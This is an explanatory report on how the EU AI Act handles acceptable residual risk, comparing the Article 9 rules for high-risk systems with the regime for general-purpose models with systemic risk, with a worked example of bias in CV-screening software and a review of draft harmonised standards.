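# Acceptable risk in EU AI law: the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models compared

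## The two sets of rules and the terms they use

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, and imposes few duties on most other AI. Two sets of rules between these extremes concern acceptable risk. The first covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or surgery, where a fault can injure people or violate their rights. The second covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models on the market and the basis for many other products.

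Neither set of rules requires a company to eliminate all risk. A company may put a system or a model on the market that could still do harm, provided the remaining risk is judged low enough to accept. In the first instance, the company itself makes that judgment. For a high-risk system, it measures the remaining risk against legal requirements, technical standards and the state of the art, meaning the level of technical practice that the law treats as a benchmark. For a frontier model, it can sign the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, under which it writes, justifies and applies its own acceptance criteria, which are the rules it fixes in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

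### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is the trained component inside it. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act has no general definition of an AI model. It defines only general-purpose models, which show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fit into many different applications. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, part of the Act's preamble, a model is an essential part of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, adding a chat window to a large language model makes it a system.

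Suppose company A trains a large language model and sells access to it. Company B uses it to build software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the software to fill vacancies. Company A is the provider of a model, and company B is the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of such a system. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The supermarket chain is a deployer, which is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. Company A has to assess what its model could do across all its uses, and company B has to assess what its software could do to applicants. If company A builds the recruitment tool itself, it has both sets of duties, because under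 Recital 97 the rules for models still apply alongside those for systems.

Article 6, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces in its 2024 wording, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first is by use. Annex III lists uses in sensitive fields, including employment, education, biometrics, law enforcement and access to essential services, and a system for any of these uses counts as high-risk. The provider can exempt such a system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

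A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent check before sale. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

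The Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk based on their capabilities. It presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

### Risk, systemic risk and residual risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) trace this formula to technical risk assessment, which depends on being able to calculate both quantities. They find a similar definition in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The formula doesn't specify how to combine the two quantities, and the choice of method can change how risks compare. For example, one system might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring ten people, and another a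 one-in-a-million chance of injuring ten thousand. Multiplying probability by severity makes the two risks equal, at 0.01 expected injuries each, but giving severity priority makes the second much worse.

Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as giving priority to severity. They also found that no official document, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines, contains a method for calculating risk. Harm in the Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which makes the gap wider because there is no agreed unit for measuring the harm from an unfair rejection letter. Gasiola and colleagues worry about what they call risk hacking, where a provider that may choose its own method can choose one that gives a low figure.

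The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, contained the same definition of risk and also defined "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability, duration and the number of people affected. The Act kept only the definition of risk. A provider still relies on the phrase "significant risk" when it takes a system out of the high-risk category, but the Act does not define it.

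Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on the model and on to their customers. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission gives the examples of a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a loss of control over an autonomous model. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models at the time, the threshold rises as models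 improve, and a capability that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary two years later.

The term "residual risk" appears in Article 9, on risk management for high-risk systems (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 3, which has contained 70 definitions since the 2026 amendment, does not define the term. Its plain meaning is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its risk management measures. If company B finds that its software marks down applicants with career breaks, it can retrain the software, warn employers about the problem and build in a human review. Any remaining chance of unfair ranking is the residual risk. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, but Article 3 does not define "acceptable" either. Its definition of systemic risk also sets no level below which that risk is acceptable.

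### The product-safety model

The high-risk rules follow an older scheme that the EU uses to regulate toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties them to the 2008 legislation that set out the scheme. Under this scheme, the law contains only essential requirements, which describe the result a product must achieve. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write the technical detail in harmonised standards, which the Commission then cites in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A manufacturer that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution, but it then has to demonstrate that the solution satisfies the law. Before sale, the manufacturer carries out a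 conformity assessment or, for some products, has an independent "notified body" do it. After sale, national market surveillance authorities monitor products and can order dangerous ones off the market.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a weaker legal effect. The European Union states in the recitals to its 2026 amendment that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so a signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can still disagree.

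### Why general-purpose models have their own chapter

Under product-safety law, a manufacturer states what its product is for, and its duties depend on that intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act took this approach and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The approach suits such models badly, because their developers cannot list every use customers will find for them, and a customer who picks one use usually cannot examine the underlying model. A list of sensitive uses would also miss the harms that worry people most about frontier models, such as help with making nerve agents, because nobody sells a model for that purpose.

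The problem became urgent during the negotiations. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Parliament's text defined a "foundation model", a model trained on broad data at scale. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead and puts the duties in a separate Chapter V. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes this as a different regulatory approach from the rest of the Act, which regulates systems, and regards the separation as deliberate.

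The result is two regimes side by side:

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | AI systems for a use in Annex III, and systems that are, or are safety components of, a product under Annex I | Models with capabilities at the frontier |
| Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | The provider; for some systems a notified body also checks before sale | The provider, which justifies its judgement to the AI Office |
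| Against what | The Act's requirements, harmonised standards and the state of the art | For signatories of the Code, acceptance criteria that the provider sets itself |
| Who supervises | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for many systems whose provider also developed the model | The AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

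EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the same fine ceilings for both sets of rules. The higher of the two amounts generally applies, but the lower applies to smaller companies under the high-risk rules.

The row on supervision simplifies the rules. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises both, but a national authority supervises a similar tool built on an unrelated company's model. The exceptions include AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure, which national authorities still supervise regardless of who made the model.

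### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Under the new Article 113, the rules on classification, the requirements for high-risk systems (including Article 9) and the duties of providers and deployers apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union said it postponed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have raised compliance costs too much.

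In November 2025, the Commission proposed a more flexible start date for the high-risk rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules would have applied at most six or twelve months after a Commission decision that harmonised standards and other tools were available. The Council and the Parliament both rejected this and fixed the dates. Companies gained certainty, but the dates now hold even if the standards are late again, in which case providers would have to judge residual risk without them.

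The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. They have applied since 2 August 2025. Arendt's *AI Act* notes that the article on fines for model providers did not yet apply in the first year, so the AI Office could not fine anyone for a breach. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. At the end of 2026, the AI Office can therefore penalise the provider of a frontier model, but Article 9 will not bind the maker of a CV-sorting tool for another year.

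The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery, because the amendment moved the EU's machinery regulation to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on sale can stay exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone having to judge its residual risk under Article 9. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030.

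## Article 9: when the remaining risk of a high-risk system counts as acceptable

Once Article 9 applies, the provider of a high-risk AI system will need a risk management system, a documented routine for finding risks, reducing them and deciding whether to accept those that remain. The routine runs throughout the AI system's life, and the provider must regularly review and update it, so any judgement that a risk is acceptable remains open to revision. The 2026 amendment did not change the article's wording, and the text in force is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

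### From finding a risk to accepting it

The provider starts by identifying and analysing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose. The Act does not define "known" or "reasonably foreseeable". In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a commentary on the Commission's draft, Schuett proposed that a risk counts as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for example by checking a public database of AI incidents. For risks that have not yet caused harm, Schuett suggested as a rule of thumb that the provider must search more thoroughly when the possible harm is more severe.

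Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. If company B sells its CV software as an aid for recruiters who read every application, it can predict that a busy recruiter will read only the top twenty. It has to plan for that, although Recital 65 does not require it to give the system extra training. The provider must also evaluate any other risks that data from the system's use after sale reveal. It then adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures.

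Point (d) of paragraph 2 requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), but point (a) covers only intended use, and misuse appears in point (b). This mismatch seems to be left over from the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that sets the institutions' texts side by side, contains a provisional compromise that covered both intended use and misuse in point (a) and deleted point (b). The final text restored point (b). The mismatch probably makes little difference in practice, because paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2.

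Paragraph 5 also ranks the measures. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", so a warning in the manual cannot replace a feasible design change. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add controls where appropriate, such as human review. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training, taking into account how much they are likely to know already.

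Article 9 requires measures that reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a biased ranking or a leak of applicants' data. The risk from each of ten hazards could be acceptable while the overall risk is not. The article contains no method for calculating the overall risk, which for CV software would mean combining unfair rejections with breaches of privacy.

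Schuett describes the process as a loop. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it adds measures and reassesses the risk. If no measure reduces the risk enough, it must stop developing or selling the system. This duty follows from Article 9's requirement that the residual risk be acceptable, though the article does not state it explicitly.

Article 9 does not set the level at which a risk becomes acceptable. It contains no number, no comparison with existing products or human performance, and no list of factors to weigh. It also says only that the risk "is judged" acceptable, without naming who judges. Since the Act places the duties in Article 9 on the provider, the provider makes that judgement. Recital 65 adds that the provider should document and explain its choice of measures and, "when relevant", involve experts and outside stakeholders, but a recital only guides interpretation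 and creates no duty. An authority or a notified body may examine the judgement later, but Article 9 gives them no level to check it against.

Paragraph 8 comes closest to an acceptance criterion. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This stops a provider from choosing a pass mark to fit the test results. However, the provider still sets the pass mark, and the article does not state that passing the tests makes the residual risk acceptable.

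### Risks the provider may leave out

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council of the European Union proposed this limit, and the negotiators had provisionally agreed to it by September 2023. It then applied only to the risks in the paragraph that lists the risk-management steps, but the final text extends it to the entire article, including the residual risk in paragraph 5.

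Suppose most large employers in a region buy the same CV software. An applicant it ranks low at one employer will rank low at all of them and may not find work anywhere. Company B can do little about this by redesigning the software, because the harm comes from the number of employers using it. Company B could argue that the risk falls outside Article 9, in which case it would not have to reduce the risk or count it in the total.

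How many risks paragraph 3 excludes from the article depends on what "mitigated" means. If any reduction is enough to keep a risk inside the article, very few are excluded, because a provider can nearly always write a useful warning, and the risk that remains after the warning still counts. If the reduction has to be substantial, the paragraph excludes risks that are hard to reduce, and some of those are serious. A system could then pass because nobody knows how to make it safer, which would be strange for a safety rule and would defeat the duty to stop that Schuett describes. The first reading therefore seems better, but the wording allows both, and no authority has yet had to choose between them.

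### Why "as far as possible" disappeared

The Commission's 2021 draft was stricter on paper. It required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable. They built the argument largely on the history of medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase:

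1. The draft left no room for cost or lost benefits. The medical devices regulation says that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without harming the balance between benefit and risk. The draft AI Act copied much of the surrounding language but omitted this qualification.
2. The Commission had read the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, because the standard let manufacturers take cost into account. A 2012 annex for the European market then ruled out "economic considerations".
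3. A provider can always add one more measure, particularly against AI risks, which are hard to predict. If it may not consider cost, it has no point at which to stop. The bodies that certify medical devices complained in 2014 that they no longer knew where that point was.
4. Companies consider cost anyway. Some consultants advised device makers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. A rule meant to create trust can therefore encourage concealment.
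5. In practice the state of the art becomes the stopping point. Device makers show that they have reduced risk as far as possible by showing that their measures are state of the art. That term is vague and may mean little more than current good practice in the industry, so standards bodies and large companies end up deciding how much risk the public bears.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take, so that it could keep up commercially with OpenAI.

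The steps on cost and stopping points are convincing. The evidence of concealment is weaker, because it shows what advice some device makers received, not how many followed it. "Unworkable" also slightly overstates the problem, since the assessors of medical devices found a way to apply the rule by accepting state-of-the-art measures as proof. The history supports a different but serious criticism, that the strict wording did not decide the outcome.

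Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which relied on reasonableness, a concept from the law of negligence. To judge what is reasonable, courts in common law countries consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much less useful they would make the activity. Lower speed limits save lives, for example, but no country sets them at five kilometres per hour. A system can also fail the test when its risks are as low as its maker can get them but still too high for the little good it does.

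Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that there are objections to a reasonableness standard. It leaves engineers to make value judgements before anyone has used the system, and their employer gains if they resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. The old wording, "as far as possible", at least signalled that the EU would not tolerate recklessness. They reply that the old wording involves the same value judgements but hides them. They want providers to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, and they want regulators and the people affected to have a say in what counts as acceptable.

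The legislators took some of the Parliament's wording and some of the Council's:

| Proposal | From | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, not all foreseeable ones | Parliament | In Article 9(2)(a) |
| Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures | Parliament | In Article 9(2)(d) |
| Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" | Parliament | In Article 9(5)(a), almost word for word |
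| Count only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce | Council | In Article 9(3), for the whole article |
| Implement the requirements in an "appropriate and proportionate" way | Parliament | "Appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | Parliament | Only in Recital 65 |
| Residual risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Parliament | Without "reasonably" |
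| Weigh measures against the system's benefits and goals | Parliament | Absent |
| Count only the risks "most likely to occur" | Council | Absent |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned that "as far as technically feasible" would be practicable only alongside the Parliament's other references to reasonableness. Read alone, the phrase is close to "as far as possible", because many feasible measures are prohibitively expensive. The final text kept the phrase but dropped the two amendments that would have softened it most: the word "reasonably" in the acceptability test and the weighing of benefits. Reasonableness still affects which risks enter the test, but it is missing from the sentence that sets out when they are acceptable.

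Two smaller changes reduced what the provider has to show. The draft required "any" residual risk to be acceptable, whereas the final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk without specifying which risks are relevant. The draft also required the provider to tell users about the residual risks it had accepted. The final text omits this requirement, although the instructions for use must still describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks.

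### Two readings of "acceptable"

Schuett defined acceptable risk using ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in technical standards, as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". On this reading, the provider weighs risks against benefits, and a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it. The provider's own appetite for risk is not decisive, because the Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Schuett acknowledged that the draft Act did not explain how to weigh risks against benefits, and noted that AI ethics had not settled questions such as how fair is fair enough.

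The final text makes this reading harder to defend than it was in 2023, since the legislators considered a clause on benefits and left it out. Martin Ebers's *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Such an analysis would also have to deal with benefits and risks that fall on different people. CV software saves employers time, while the residual risk falls on applicants, who did not choose it. Weighing one against the other assumes that the employers' convenience can make up for the applicants' lost opportunities, and a software company cannot tell from "the current values of society" when that is fair.

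The other reading comes from safety engineering. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), interprets Article 9 through the principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a company may stop as soon as a measure costs slightly more than it gains. Teichmann also expects the residual risk to shrink over time, because a bias that nobody could remove last year becomes unacceptable once a good technique for removing it exists.

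This reading gives providers a stopping point and fits the words "appropriate" and "balance" elsewhere in the article. But Article 9 does not contain the phrase "reasonably practicable", even though Fraser and Bello y Villarino had suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise between the Commission and the Parliament. The Commission had also rejected the principle for medical devices. "Technically feasible" describes what a company can do, regardless of cost.

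ALARP is also hard to apply to fundamental rights. To judge whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, the provider has to value the harm it prevents, and the harm from an unfair rejection has no agreed unit. ALARP also normally comes with an upper limit, above which a risk is intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce. Teichmann finds that limit in the Act's list of banned practices. But the list bans particular uses of AI, and CV screening is not among them, so it doesn't limit how biased a CV tool may be. A provider has to look to discrimination law for that limit. ALARP is a sensible method for providers, but the evidence that Article 9 requires it is weak.

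### A CV-screening tool in numbers

Company B tests its recruitment software on applicants from two groups, assumed here to be equally qualified. The software selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B for interview. Company B finds that the software penalises career breaks, which are more common in group B, and retrains it. The rates are now 30% and 27%.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
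|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 30% | 30% |
| Group B selected | 24% | 27% |
| Gap | 6 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Group B's rate as a share of group A's | 80% | 90% |
| Interviews group B loses per 1,000 applicants | 60 | 30 |

Article 9 requires company B to include discrimination in its risk analysis, because discrimination in recruitment is a foreseeable risk to a fundamental right. The company must choose its metric and threshold before the final test. It must retrain the software if that is feasible, and may not simply warn employers about the bias. It must also consider that recruiters may read only the top of the list, and reassess the risk when data from real use come in. If the groups differ by ethnic origin, company B needs sensitive data to measure the gap between them. EU law allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases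 and under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment lets them do so while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

Company B decides whether the remaining gap of three points is acceptable and how to measure it. As a rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The software would have narrowly passed that test even before retraining. If the threshold were a gap of two points, it would fail even after retraining. Article 9 permits either threshold if it suits the system's purpose, but does not say how to determine whether it does.

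The size of the test also matters. If company B tested 1,000 applicants from each group, sampling error means that the true gap after retraining could plausibly be anywhere from about minus one to plus seven points, so the test cannot show that retraining removed the bias or even reduced it. With 10,000 applicants per group, the range narrows to between about two and four points. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a cautious company can base its risk estimate on the top of such a range and an optimistic one on the bottom. They also show that the estimate depends heavily on which event the company considers. A single applicant from group B has a 3% chance of losing an interview because of the bias, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 such applicants loses one is practically 100%.

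Suppose that a further redesign, costing €200,000, would raise group B's rate to 29%. A literal reading of Article 9 requires the redesign because it is technically feasible. Under Schuett's reading, company B could ask whether the software's benefits already clearly outweigh a gap of three points. Under Teichmann's, it would compare the cost with the harm avoided. If the software screens 1,000 applicants from group B over its lifetime, the redesign gains them 20 interviews at €10,000 each, and company B might call that grossly disproportionate. If it screens 100,000, the cost falls to €100 per interview, and the redesign is much harder to refuse. Company B still has to decide for itself what an interview is worth to an applicant who would otherwise not get one.

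## What harmonised standards and the state of the art settle, and what they leave open

Company B, which makes the CV-screening software, would not have to decide alone how much bias is acceptable if the state of the art or a harmonised standard set the level. Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take account of the state of the art, and European standards bodies are writing a harmonised standard on risk management. Both help providers find and reduce risks, but neither so far sets an acceptable level of risk.

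### How a moving state of the art binds a provider

Article 8(1) requires high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI and related technologies. The Act does not define the phrase. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks the standards bodies to write the AI standards, defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and accepted by practitioners as good practice. It does not necessarily include the latest research if that is still experimental.

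The words "at a given time" mean that the duty changes as good practice changes. Suppose company B starts selling its software in January 2028, when good practice is to compare selection rates for men and women and for ethnic groups, one characteristic at a time. By 2030, careful developers also test combinations, such as women over fifty, because experience has shown that a tool can pass every single-characteristic test and still fail such a group. Company B's old test is now out of date, even though the Act has not been amended. Article 9 obliges the company to review its risk management regularly, so at the next review it must adopt the newer test or have a good reason not to. A reason may be enough, because "taking into account" is weaker than "complying with". An authority that doubts the reason can compare company B's methods with published standards, the research literature and competing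 products.

The definition also protects providers. If a university group published a promising technique for removing bias last month, company B does not have to use it yet.

However, the state of the art describes what developers can do, not how much risk the public should bear. If good tools achieve a gap of one percentage point between two groups, company B would struggle to defend a gap of three. But if no tool on the market does better than five points, five may still be unacceptable, because Article 9 requires an acceptable residual risk and a whole industry can fall short of that. A provider in such an industry will still point to its competitors, as device makers did in the history that Fraser and Bello y Villarino tell. The reference to "consolidated findings of science" gives an authority some grounds to reject industry custom, but only where science has reached a finding, and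 it has reached none on which fairness measure to use or how large a gap to tolerate.

### A late set of standards

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in June 2021. The Commission first asked them for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry into the process. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. In a June 2025 decision, the Commission replaced its first request with one that matched the final Act, and asked for standards in ten areas by 31 August 2025. For risk management, it asked for specifications that cover every element of Article 9, but it did not set a level of acceptable risk or ask the standards bodies to set one.

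CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national standards bodies. In October 2025 they decided to speed up the AI standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the enquiry on a draft ends positively, they may skip the vote and deal with any comments in the next edition, a measure they describe as exceptional and temporary. If they do this for the risk management standard, a well-founded objection to how it treats acceptable risk could go unanswered until the second edition.

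The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) notes that the standard supports Article 17. It therefore covers how a provider organises its work, and following it gives company B no presumption that the residual bias in its software is acceptable.

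The table combines the status list in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), dated 10 July 2026, with later information. Danish Standards runs the committee's secretariat. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry since May 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
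| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September 2026 |

The risk management draft matters most for residual risk. It reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. Danish Standards gave 30 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. DIN, the German standards body, held its own consultation on a bilingual version from 11 September to 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

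If CEN and CENELEC publish the standard on 30 March 2027 as planned, the Commission will still have to assess and cite it, which took less than three months after publication for EN 18286. At the same speed, providers would have a cited standard by the end of June 2027, about five months before the postponed rules for Annex III systems apply. That leaves little room for another delay. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the planned publication, so the Commission may have to extend it.

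Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans to do so at that stage but could issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### What the draft on risk management requires

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and requires each provider to set its own objective criteria for accepting risks. The wording of Article 9 leaves unclear who evaluates whether the residual risk is acceptable, but the draft's introduction names the provider.

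The draft standard does add discipline to how a company decides which risks are acceptable. It requires management to have a policy for setting the acceptance criteria. It has separate clauses on criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, for which Article 9 gives no method. Other clauses cover staff competence, testing, the order in which to apply risk controls, and a file of records covering the whole process. One annex deals with acceptance criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, and another with the evidence behind the criteria. Both annexes are "informative", which in a standard means they are guidance that a company may ignore.

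Under this scheme, company B could accept a gap of up to three percentage points between groups, while a competitor accepts up to two. Both could conform to the standard if they followed the process and could support their choices with evidence. An applicant from the disadvantaged group would face different odds depending on whose software the employer bought.

The draft's definitions support a stricter view of acceptable risk. In the copy that iTeh Standards publishes, harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no loss. If company B's software collects more personal data than it needs, it may harm even an applicant who gets the job. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights such as privacy, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. For an absolute right, it is hard to see how a provider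 could set any acceptance criterion above zero. But that limit comes from the law on fundamental rights, and few complaints about recruitment software involve absolute rights.

For everything else, the draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", wording that Schuett took from the same international guide. A note in the draft recommends consultation so that the provider considers different views when defining its criteria. The provider still has to work out what society's values imply for a gap of three points.

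The emphasis on process reflects the Act itself. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements and removed those that impose no duty of their own on companies. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then classified the remaining 87. Most required a process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Lawyers might have classified some of the requirements differently, but the result helps explain why a standard built on these articles is mostly about procedure.

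The European Commission plans to assess the finished standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company's competence or resources. A standard that lets each provider choose its own level of acceptable risk and includes a clause on staff competence may not pass. But the Commission may be flexible, since its request for the standards allows "process-based" specifications and it has already cited EN 18286, which is about how companies organise themselves.

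### The medical-device precedent

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, already required manufacturers to set objective criteria and likewise left the acceptable levels open. A device maker's management defines a policy for acceptable risk, and each device's risk management plan must contain criteria based on that policy, including criteria for accepting risks whose probability cannot be estimated. In practice, many companies draw up a grid of probability against severity and mark which squares are acceptable, and two makers of infusion pumps can mark different squares and both conform to the standard.

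So even in a mature field, the provider decides much of what counts as a safe product. It states the intended purpose, lists the hazards, chooses the scales for probability and severity, and draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. For medical devices, three things outside the company limit this freedom.

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, so they cannot stop just because a risk falls in the acceptable part of their own risk grid. Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar effect, because it requires risks to be reduced as far as technically feasible. If company B can feasibly cut the gap from three points to one, it must do so even though its own criterion allows three. The criterion matters most for the risk that remains after all feasible measures have been taken.

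The regulation also requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the device's benefits, which the manufacturer has to support with clinical evidence. ISO 14971 has a clause on this weighing. The AI draft follows ISO 14971's sequence closely, from evaluating residual risk to checking that risk control is complete, but its table of contents lists no separate clause on benefits, and Article 9 has none either.

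Standards for particular products set numerical limits. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, limits leakage current through a part in direct contact with the heart to 10 microamperes in normal use. Manufacturers therefore do not have to work out for themselves how much leakage society accepts.

| | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management standard | ISO 14971 | prEN 18228, still a draft |
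| Who sets the acceptance criteria | The manufacturer | The provider |
| Duty to reduce risk | As far as possible without harming the benefit-risk balance | As far as technically feasible |
| Weighing of benefits | Required | Not in Article 9 |
| Numerical limits for particular hazards | In product standards | None in the one AI standard cited so far |

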